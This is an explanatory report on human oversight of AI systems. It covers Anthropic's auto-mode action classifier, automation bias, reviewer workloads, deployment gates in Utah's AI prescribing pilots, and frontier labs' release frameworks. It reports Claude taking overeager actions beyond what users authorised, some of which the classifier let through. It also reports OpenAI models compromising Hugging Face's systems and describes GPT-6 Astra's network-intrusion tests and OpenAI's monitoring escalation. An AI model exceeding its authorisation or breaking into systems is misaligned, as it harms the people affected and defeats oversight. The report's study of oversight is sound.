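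The case against relying on users' clicks is still strong. Most organisations would want a catch rate several times higher than 13.6% before basing a deployment decision on it. But this doesn't mean that people are poor reviewers in general, or that a clinic should replace its clinicians with a classifier.

### When the automated check hands control back

Anthropic calls the arrangement with the classifier auto mode, and made it the default for new sessions on several paid plans from 14 August 2026. Actions that only read files, edits inside the project's folder, and actions that users' narrower rules already allow go ahead without the classifier. All other actions go to a fast yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, a slower stage reasons about it and makes the final decision.

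In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates for the filter alone and for the two stages together. "Overeager" actions are real cases in which Claude went beyond what the user had authorised.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions allowed (52 real actions) | Data leaks allowed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
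| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower stage removes nearly all the needless blocks but lets through more dangerous actions, which is the same trade-off as moving a threshold. The 0.4% is also evidence against part of the objection to the August experiment, because it means the classifier, at least in its March version, wasn't blocking nearly everything.

The classifier's miss rate was 17% in March and 11% in August, but this is poor evidence of improvement. The March test included only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 9% to 30%. The tests also differed in difficulty, since the August commands were clearly dangerous while many of the March cases depended on what the user had agreed to. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For example, a request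 to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise Claude to overwrite the code's shared history.

Users should catch this kind of error easily, because they know what they meant. The hired testers didn't have that knowledge because the projects weren't theirs, so the experiment may understate how much a developer adds on questions of consent.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without trying to get around the block. It often finds one or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If Claude is running unattended, the program ends instead. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's launch announcement, describes the return to manual approval as a response to an agent that keeps trying actions the classifier blocks.

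Three blocks in a row are a reasonable escalation trigger because a person is needed either to restrain the agent or to correct the classifier. The classifier's mistakes can cluster, since Claude may retry a harmless action in a slightly different form and be blocked for the same reason. If the mistakes were independent and affected 0.4% of harmless actions, three in a row would be extremely rare. The limit of twenty covers an agent that mixes blocked actions with permitted ones and so never reaches three in a row.

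The user who then gets a prompt has seen fewer that day and has more reason to expect trouble. That should make the user more attentive, though Anthropic's experiment didn't test this. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice is sensible only if they review more carefully than the testers did.

### Automation bias

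Approval fatigue grows with the number of requests. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when other available evidence contradicts it, can mislead a reviewer even on the first case. The reviewer may not look for that evidence, or may see it and trust the machine over it.

Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians catch errors in AI advice in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They randomly divided 44 physicians in Pakistan into two groups and gave everyone six written cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. That group averaged 73% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for the group with unaltered advice, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. All the physicians had completed 20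 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, so this kind of training doesn't remove the problem. Because both groups had AI advice, the study measures the harm from wrong advice but doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better without any.

In another experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2025), Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI advice. The advice improved their performance overall, but in 7% of evaluations, wrong advice led a specialist to replace a correct unaided estimate with a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them worse.

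The overall improvement matters as much to the clinic as the 7%. A clinician with a draft may well be more accurate than one without, but still be poor at catching the draft's own errors, which is the purpose of an escalation path.

Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered images for a target. The searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who almost never find anything tend to stop looking sooner. If the same applies to reading drafts, a better model could lower the clinicians' catch rate, because they would see fewer errors. A more selective escalation trigger should raise it, because a larger share of the cases it sends would be wrong.

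### Helping reviewers to notice

One remedy is to have reviewers form their own judgement before they see the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with other designs that make people stop and think. Their 199 participants chose ingredient substitutions for meals with help from a simulated AI. With these designs, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions than when the AI explained its reasoning, but they still accepted some, and they liked the most effective designs least. Reviewers who judge first can still defer to the machine, as the pathologists' 7% shows.

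At the clinic, the clinician might read the patient's message and record and write down the right dose before opening the draft. If that added a minute to every review, the day's 1,000 reviews would take 67 hours, more than the seven clinicians have. They would have time to do it for the 100 or so escalated drafts that state or change a dose, which would add less than two hours.

The order of information matters for similar reasons. AWS's guidance recommends giving reviewers the agent's reasoning, but a fluent justification may persuade them to approve a bad action. Anthropic hides Claude's explanations from its classifier to prevent this, and found that the classifier did worse on overeager actions when it saw Claude's messages and tool results. People may not respond as a language model does, but there is no harm in putting the patient's record above the assistant's reasoning on the screen.

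An organisation can also ask people to review plans instead of individual steps. An office manager who approves "order vaccine, move old rotas to the archive, email the supplier" makes one decision and can see what the steps are for, whereas step-by-step approval might take thirty decisions. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans, but no experiment here compares how many planted errors they find in plans and in steps. Plan review also can't catch a dangerous command that the agent adds later. It works best alongside an automatic check on each action, with a new request to the person if the agent needs to depart from the plan.

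Seeded test cases are the most direct way to learn a team's catch rate. Airport security uses software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Suppose the clinic adds ten drafts with known errors to the queue each day, which take half an hour to review. Over 20 working days, that makes 200 tests. If the clinicians catch 170, their measured catch rate is 85%, and the true rate is probably between 79% and 89%.

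The seeded errors have to resemble the assistant's real mistakes, or the clinic will measure how well people spot obvious fakes. The software must also block seeded drafts from reaching patients, even if a clinician approves them. Staff should know that the tests exist. Quick feedback after a miss can teach them what to look for, and the occasional planted error makes errors less rare. If the clinic uses the results to punish individuals, clinicians may protect themselves by rejecting sound drafts, so it should track false alarms too.

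If the catch rate is low, the threshold formula justifies fewer reviews, so it may be better to improve the reviews or give the assistant less to do.

### How many cases can reviewers handle?

Careful review takes time, and waiting time rises steeply when reviewers are nearly fully occupied. The clinic escalates 1,000 drafts a day, 10% of the total, and reviewing them takes 50 hours. Its seven clinicians have 56 hours a day between them if they do nothing else, so their load, the share of that time spent reviewing, is 89%.

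The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer, cases that arrive at random, and review times that vary randomly around an average. The mean time from a draft's arrival to the end of its review is then

mean time = service time/(1 − load)

To derive the formula, let S be the average review time and T the average total time. A new draft waits for the N drafts already there and then for its own review, so T = S + N × S. On average, N equals the arrival rate multiplied by T. The arrival rate multiplied by S is the load, so N × S equals load × T. That gives T = S + load × T, which rearranges to the formula.

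| Load | Mean time for a three-minute review |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6 minutes |
| 80% | 15 minutes |
| 90% | 30 minutes |
| 95% | 1 hour |
| 99% | 5 hours |

At 100% there is no stable average, because the backlog keeps growing.

If each of the seven clinicians has a separate list, the formula gives a mean time of 28 minutes. A small change to a confidence threshold could easily raise escalations by a tenth, to 1,100 a day. The load would then be 98% and the mean time 168 minutes, six times as long. One shared list is much faster because no clinician sits idle while a colleague has a backlog. The standard extension of the formula to seven reviewers gives a mean of about 6 minutes for 1,000 drafts and about 26 minutes for 1,100.

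These are long-run averages for a steady stream of cases, but patients' messages arrive unevenly. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 drafts arrive between nine and ten in the morning and the rest come evenly over the next seven hours. The clinicians can review 140 an hour, so by ten o'clock 160 are waiting. After that, 100 arrive each hour, so the backlog shrinks by only 40 an hour and lasts until two in the afternoon, even though the team has enough hours to review all the day's drafts. Urgent messages need to go to the front, and the time limit on each escalation should reflect the morning peak.

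To keep the load at 80%, the clinic would need 62.5 hours of reviewing time, or eight clinicians. The spare time covers busy mornings, sick leave and difficult cases, though a manager may see it as waste.

Reviewers can also shorten a queue by reading less carefully. If clinicians cut each review from three minutes to two, the 1,000 drafts take 33 hours and the wait nearly disappears, which looks like an improvement to anyone tracking only waiting time. The clinic should therefore track review time and the catch rate on seeded drafts as well as queue length, and define review capacity as the number of cases its clinicians can examine properly.

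### OpenAI's review team

The same arithmetic applies to ChatGPT on a far larger scale. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, the company's systems detect conversations in which users appear to be planning to harm others and send them to "a small team trained on our usage policies", which can take action, including banning accounts. When users express suicidal intent, OpenAI trains the model to direct them to professional help, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States.

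The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" of reviewers who have to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing material. One former reviewer, Sarah, felt that the job amounted to reading people's diaries. If the team can't keep up, material is arriving faster than it can be reviewed, and some chats will wait until a review can no longer prevent anything. Reading a million messages for one minute each would take more than 400 people a full working week.

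Sending every sign of suicidal intent to a person would require a much larger operation. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than 1.35 million people, show signs of suicidal planning or intent. Spending three minutes on each of them would take reviewers 67,500 hours a week, the work of about 1,700 full-time staff. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.5% of the other users would send reviewers about 4.5 million more people a week.

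OpenAI is large enough to afford many more reviewers, but staffing alone is unlikely to solve the problem because a person in danger may need an answer within minutes. An immediate referral to a crisis line is a sensible default while a case waits for review, though the user still has to make the call. Reliably ranking cases by urgency would also help the team reach the worst ones sooner.

Reports from outside the company need reviewers too. In *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, CCDH describes submitting 20 reports of harmful content through OpenAI's reporting form for EU users and receiving no response to 19 of them. The sample is small and CCDH campaigns against online harms, but an unanswered report is a failure of the escalation path, however good the detector is.

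A reviewed case can still end badly if the reviewers' threshold for further action is too high. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI flagged and banned an account belonging to the suspect in the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting in Canada about eight months before the shooting, but didn't refer her to the police.

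## How is a go/no-go deployment gate set?

A serious case can get through because the trigger misses it, the queue is too long or the reviewer does too little. Before release, an organisation therefore has to decide how well the system and its reviewers must perform together. NIST's MANAGE 1.1 calls for that decision but leaves the criteria to the organisation.

The hypothetical clinic has too few reviewers to let the assistant answer all 10,000 daily messages. Suppose its managers propose that the assistant answer only questions about appointments, directions and collecting prescriptions, which make up about 4,000 messages a day. Nobody would read a reply before it was sent unless a trigger routed it to a nurse.

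### From the intended use to the limits

The managers first write down the intended use precisely enough that anyone can tell when a message falls outside it. Here, the system serves adult patients, covers three subjects and gives no advice about symptoms or doses. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, an outline for companies that want to run a pilot, has applicants state who the product serves and which vulnerable groups can use it, and describe the customer's experience from start to finish.

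The next consideration is the alternative without AI, which at the clinic is a team of receptionists who answer within four hours and get about 1 in 100 appointment times wrong. The comparison should include whatever else the old process achieved. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an essay on Doctronic's pilot, raises the question of what the older, slower kind of renewal achieved. *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, partly answers it by pointing out that renewing a prescription often means judging whether the patient's condition has changed, a blood test is overdue or a newer medicine interacts with the old one. But some patients' real alternative is to go without treatment for months.

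Evidence of benefit can arrive late. About three months into Doctronic's pilot, Utah had no robust evidence of benefit because most outcome measures were scheduled for later phases, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Checking safety first protects patients, but the early gates can then test only whether harm is low, not whether the benefit justifies it.

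The managers then name the harms and give each its own limit and test.

| Harm | Limit | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A patient mentions an urgent symptom and no nurse sees the message | 1 in 1,000 such messages | Run the assistant on past messages that two nurses have marked as urgent |
| A reply reveals another patient's details | 1 in 10,000 replies | Software compares each draft with the patient's record |
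| A reply gives the wrong time or place | 1 in 100 replies | Staff check drafts against the booking system |

The limit for appointments matches the receptionists' record. The other two are stricter because a delayed emergency or a leak of a patient's record is worse and harder to fix. Utah's office uses the same principle to decide what it will test.

Rates are hard to judge, so it helps to convert each limit into a number of events. Managers who would approve a 99.9% catch rate may hesitate when they see how many patients it would miss. If 1% of the 4,000 daily messages mention an urgent symptom, that makes 40 a day, and a limit of 1 in 1,000 allows one to get past the nurses every 25 days, or about 15 a year.

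### Who decides, and what happens after a failure

In Utah, a company can propose its own benchmarks, but the AI office and the agency that regulates the profession must approve them before anyone signs the agreement. The head of that agency also signs, which gives the agency a veto, as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy explains. The state's medical licensing board can only advise. It called for Doctronic's pilot to be suspended, with the support of 11 of its 14 members, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), but the pilot was not stopped.

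At the clinic, the medical director could make the decision, but the senior nurse could veto a launch over urgent messages, and the privacy officer could veto it over leaks. None of the three should report to whoever bought the assistant or have a bonus that depends on the launch date.

The managers also need to write down what happens if the assistant fails a test, because otherwise people will probably debate whether it really failed. If the assistant gives too many wrong times, the supplier fixes the fault and the clinic tests again on new messages. If it misses urgent symptoms, every message that mentions the body goes to a nurse, or the project ends. In Utah's pilots, a company that misses a benchmark is stopped from advancing, not just given more time to meet it.

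### Why the limits come before the results

A team that has worked on a system for months and sees a 1.3% error rate will find reasons why that is close enough to 1%. Some of the reasons may be good, but nobody can tell whether the team would have accepted them before seeing the result.

Some evidence for choosing the measure in advance comes from medicine. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease that a single US institute had funded. Of the trials published before 2000, 17 of 30 reported a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of those published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, 2 of 25 did. Treatments and standards of care also changed, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

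Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a system will pass by luck. A system with a 3% failure rate has about a 5% chance of completing 100 cases without a failure. If the team makes ten small changes that have no effect and runs a new test of 100 cases after each, the chance of at least one test with no failures is about 40%. The clinic should record every attempt, including those the supplier made before delivery.

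Sometimes a limit has to change because testing reveals a harm that nobody had listed. A sensible rule lets the decision-makers tighten a limit at any time but loosen one only with a written reason, the agreement of everyone who holds a veto, and a new test.

### What an average can hide

Utah tightened a gate in this way during Doctronic's pilot. Originally, the company could apply to move to the second phase after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines needs its own 250, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Under the old rule, a group that physicians had hardly checked could have advanced because of a good record on common blood pressure pills. The office also took two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, off the list.

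This kind of gate can take a long time to pass. Nonalgorithmic, using state data that journalists obtained, reports that Doctronic had 2,317 refill requests from January to September 2026. That is about 257 a month. At that rate, a group that accounts for 5% of requests would take more than 19 months to reach 250. An agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended at most twice, by 12 months each time. Rarely used medicines may therefore never leave the first phase, which seems right, since nobody will have much evidence about them.

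An average error rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. IBM's was wrong on about 12% of faces overall, so it would have passed a gate with a 15% limit on overall error, but it was wrong on 35% of darker-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men.

The average can also mix trivial errors with dangerous ones. If 99.5% of the clinic assistant's replies were correct, the 20 wrong ones each day might be wrong room numbers or ignored reports of chest pain. To distinguish such errors, Doctronic rates each disagreement between its AI and the physicians for medical risk. In the state's early update, the ratings ranged from no risk to "minor-to-moderate". A gate can then include a limit on errors at each level of severity, and exceeding any limit should stop the release,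 whatever the overall score.

### How much does a clean test prove?

Suppose the clinic tests 100 replies and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that one reply is fine is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent replies are all fine is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

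p ≈ 3/n

| Independent cases with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 100 clean replies, the clinic still can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 3%, or almost 120 failures a day among 4,000 replies. To meet its three limits, the clinic needs about 3,000 clean cases for urgent symptoms, 30,000 for leaks and 300 for appointments. Software can check 30,000 drafts quickly. The 3,000 urgent messages are harder to get. At 40 a day, they would take 75 days to arrive, so the clinic would have to search its archive for them.

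One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. With one failure, the clinic would need about 4,700 cases to support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

Requiring a test with no failures can also reject good systems. If an assistant's true failure rate is 1 in 3,000, a third of the 1-in-1,000 limit, it has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 cases without a failure. A test of about 10,500 cases that allows up to five failures gives the same protection and would pass this assistant 86% of the time. The clinic has to choose between the two designs before testing starts, because an allowance for failures means little if someone adds it afterwards.

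The formula also holds only if the cases are independent. Three thousand rewordings of the same 30 messages are closer to 30 independent cases than to 3,000.

As with conformal prediction, the test cases must also resemble real ones. Messages that staff invent will probably be tidier than what patients write. When the model version changes, the count of clean cases restarts at zero.

Finally, the bound depends on how many failures reviewers catch. If they catch only half, 100 cases with no recorded failure support an upper bound of about 6% on the failure rate. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's software testers, the bound would be about 22%.

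### Utah's acne pilot

Nolla Health's acne pilot began in October 2026. The stages below come from the company's announcement, as reported in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), and match what the state has published.

| Stage | Patients and minimum length | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100, at least four weeks | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes out |
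| 2 | Up to 500, at least eight weeks | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect |

ASCO AI in Oncology gives a different number of physicians and different timing for the later reviews, but the state and the company agree with each other, so their version is probably right.

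To advance, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with physicians and written approval from the state. Nolla says it also needs zero serious adverse events, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy instead lists zero missed hard stops "across hundreds of cases". A hard stop is a rule that blocks a patient or passes them to a person, for instance if they are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne. If the AI prescribed to a pregnant woman who came to no harm, Nolla would meet its own condition but not the state's. The first stage has 100 patients, so it can't easily supply the hundreds of cases in the state's condition.

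The agreement, published by the Utah Department of Commerce, forbids the company to disclaim liability for physical or medical harm in its terms of service. The state can end any pilot at any time. Under the state's published rules, the company must report a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach within 24 hours. The AI must then immediately stop prescribing autonomously, and physicians go back to reviewing everything.

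If none of the first 100 patients have a serious adverse event, the upper bound on the rate is 3%. If none of the first 500 do, it is 0.6%, so the true rate could still be 1 in 200. That would be poor evidence for a drug that could kill someone, but it may be enough for this pilot because the AI can choose only low-risk creams and gels such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, whose usual side effect is irritated skin.

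The agreement rate is less informative than it looks. If physicians disagreed in 5 of 100 cases, Nolla would meet the 95% limit, but the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 10%. The short list of treatments also makes agreement easier. If physicians would give the same cream to 80% of patients, a program that recommended it to everyone would score 80% without examining anyone's face. Before launch, Nolla reported that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations, but that figure is hard to judge without knowing what such a program would have scored. Automation bias may also raise agreement if physicians see the AI's recommendation first.

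The strength of the evidence on hard stops depends on how many patients should have triggered one. If ten of the first 100 should have, and the AI stopped all ten, it could still miss up to 26% of such patients. (For so few cases, the exact formula is better than 3/n.) The AI learns about pregnancy from a questionnaire. If a patient leaves it out and the physicians work from the same answers, they won't notice either, and the stage will appear to have no errors.

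The gates also don't account for skin colour. The AI relies partly on a face scan, and redness is harder to see on dark skin. Fewer than 2% of people in Utah are Black, so the first 100 patients may include only one or two Black people. The state could require a minimum number of patients with darker skin before each gate, as it now sets minimums for Doctronic's groups of medicines.

The stages may also be too short to show whether the treatment works, since acne creams often take two or three months. The first stage can end after four weeks, when physicians will know whether they agreed with the prescriptions but not whether the patients' skin improved.

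Acne is still a reasonable place to start, because mistakes are mostly mild and reversible. But the pilot excludes oral isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects, so the results can't justify letting AI prescribe that drug. That would need a new gate, with much stricter limits and far more patients.

### Silent trials, limited release and rollback

An organisation can use a silent trial to test the system on real cases before its mistakes can affect anyone. The system runs on live cases alongside staff, but they don't see its output and none of it takes effect. At the clinic, the assistant would draft replies for a few weeks while the receptionists answered as usual, and staff would then compare the two sets of replies.

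Silent trials can expose serious faults. In 2022, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues described one for a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. The model's AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks cases, fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than chance. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the image format had changed. After the team corrected for these differences, the AUROC recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91.

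A silent trial can't show how people will react to the assistant, including whether they will rely on it too much or misunderstand its replies, because nobody sees its drafts. Testing this requires a limited release. If the clinic began with 5% of the 4,000 messages and the assistant gave the wrong time in 5% of its replies, ten patients a day would be affected rather than 200. The clinic should choose those patients at random, because volunteers are likely to be younger and more at ease with software than later users.

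Each step needs a rollback plan, a way to return to the previous version or the previous level of human checking. Utah's outline for applicants includes one for when adverse events occur or performance gets worse. The previous arrangement must still be available, which it won't be if the clinic lets its receptionists go after a good first month. Nolla has a similar problem in its third stage, where physicians routinely review a tenth of prescriptions. After a severe adverse event, they would suddenly have to review every prescription, unless the company temporarily stopped taking patients.

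Rollback also doesn't undo replies already sent. The clinic needs a list of everyone who received a reply from the faulty version, so that staff can contact them.

### Fixed limits or a written argument?

The gates described so far have fixed limits, and a system that misses one doesn't pass. The main alternative is a safety case, a structured written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The decision-makers judge the argument as a whole. Defence, offshore oil and railways have used safety cases for decades, and England's health service has required them for health software.

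For the clinic, the top claim might be that the assistant won't delay anyone's urgent care. Supporting claims would be that it recognises urgent messages, that a nurse reads those messages within ten minutes, and that staff can switch the assistant off at night. Each claim needs evidence, such as a test, a queue record or a drill. A critic then tries to find flaws in the argument, perhaps by asking what happens when a patient sends a photograph of a rash with no text.

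The best reason to use a safety case is that limits cover only the harms somebody has listed, and meeting each limit doesn't prove that the parts work together. Because a safety case is a written argument, it can also deal with harms too rare to test. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a million cases would take about three million cases without a failure, so an organisation that needs such assurance has to argue partly from how the system works, for example that it has no access to the payment account. The developers of the most capable models face this difficulty in their own release frameworks.

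The weakness of a safety case is that the people who write it usually want the system released, and a long document can look thorough when it isn't. In 2006, a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that preparing it had become a paperwork exercise because those involved assumed the aircraft was safe after 30 years of flying. A fixed limit is cruder but much harder to argue around, and a small organisation can apply it without hiring experts in safety arguments.

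For most deployers, fixed limits make sense as the minimum, with a short written argument for what the limits don't cover. The clinic could then use a good argument to reject a system that met every limit, but never to approve one that failed a limit. Utah's pilots come close to this, since a company that meets its benchmarks still needs the state's approval to advance. They would be stronger if the state published its reasons for each decision, so that the medical board and other critics could check them for flaws.

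## How do frontier AI developers decide whether to release a model?

The companies that build the most capable, or "frontier", models base their deployment gates mainly on what a model can do. A clinic can count wrong appointment times and set a limit on them, but these companies also have to guard against disasters that have never happened and so have no failure rate to measure, such as a novice making a biological weapon with a model's help. A company defines a dangerous capability in advance and tests new models for it. If a model has the capability, the company must put certain safeguards in place before releasing the model or, for the most dangerous capabilities, before developing it further.

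OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each written a framework of this kind. The frameworks began as voluntary documents, but according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, they have since served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. California's law requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework, but lets them choose the thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets such legal duties, but the company still bases its decisions about the most serious risks on its older Preparedness Framework.

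### How OpenAI's framework works

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold could significantly increase an existing risk, and a model at the Critical threshold could create a new kind of threat.

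In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit attacks today, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

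The decision takes five steps.

1. OpenAI runs automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached a capability. The tests use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it.

2. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders. It judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for a deeper study by experts. The scores inform this judgement but don't settle it.

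3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a report on how severe harm could come about, which safeguard addresses each route, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains.

4. The group recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards.

5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision. A committee of the board can review it, and the board can reverse it.

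The advisory group has little independent power. The company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and can decide without it. Nobody below OpenAI's board can veto the chief executive, whereas the senior nurse and the privacy officer at the clinic could each veto a launch.

### Three frameworks compared

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in force since 8 July 2026. The policy relies heavily on risk reports, which the company publishes with redactions and sometimes submits to external reviewers. Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. Under the framework, a model that reaches a "critical capability level" needs a safety case.

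| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | High and Critical, in three areas | Capability thresholds, including biological weapons and AI-accelerated research | Critical capability levels, including biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Google's internal governance councils |
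| Who advises | The Safety Advisory Group, and outside experts if it wants them | Internal reviewers, and external reviewers for some risk reports | The staff who prepare and review the safety case |
| Is internal use gated? | Yes at Critical, and for large-scale use of models rated High in cybersecurity | Risk reports can cover models that only staff use | Yes, for large-scale use at the AI research levels |
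| What can the company waive? | Some safeguards, if a rival releases a comparable model without them | It has no unconditional duty to pause, and some commitments depend on competitors | It presents its safeguards partly as recommendations that work only if the whole industry adopts them |

All three companies make some allowance for competitors. OpenAI reasons that if another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protections, the world is already less safe and OpenAI's own safeguards achieve less. OpenAI may then relax its requirements, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, it acknowledges the change publicly, and its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's. The last condition matters most because developers that share it can't relax their safeguards below one another's, so the minimum level of protection would depend on the least careful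 serious competitor without such a rule.

Gates on internal use matter because staff may work with a model for months before the public does. A model that could break into well-protected systems could cause harm from inside the company's network even if the company never released it.

### The first "Critical" model

GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out the rating. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It also stopped some training for two weeks after a separate incident in which other OpenAI models compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

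OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an escalation path in the company's new monitoring. Automated detectors pass suspicious activity to more powerful automated investigators, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If a critical security boundary has probably been crossed, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors.

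By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to make the rating definite. Astra scored 100% on a public test of building attacks from known software flaws, but according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it may have seen some of those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unreported flaws.

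Experts also tested Astra on real software, supervising it for safety but giving it no ideas. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a widely used web browser. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the released version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to successfully attack that version. Astra also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account in less than 12 hours.

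The results from Irregular, an outside security lab, were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven that Irregular classes as "Elite", and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. These results could have been used to argue for a lower rating, on the grounds that Astra couldn't yet break into "many" such systems. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, although it meant extra work and delay.

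Later evidence supports that choice. On 1 December the UK government's AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the network's design had gone through a security review and that nobody had planted a way in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

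The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). But the simulation had no security team to notice the intrusion, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models a head start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards used in the public versions. The test is good evidence of the models' capability, which is what the rating measures, but it can't show whether a customer could misuse them. It also came three months after GPT-6 Astra's release, so it could confirm the rating but not inform the original decision.

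### What the Critical rating required

OpenAI's framework requires it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The company stopped some work on Astra and continued the rest under stricter controls. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. These steps are consistent with the framework if the stricter controls met the Critical standard, which OpenAI itself defined.

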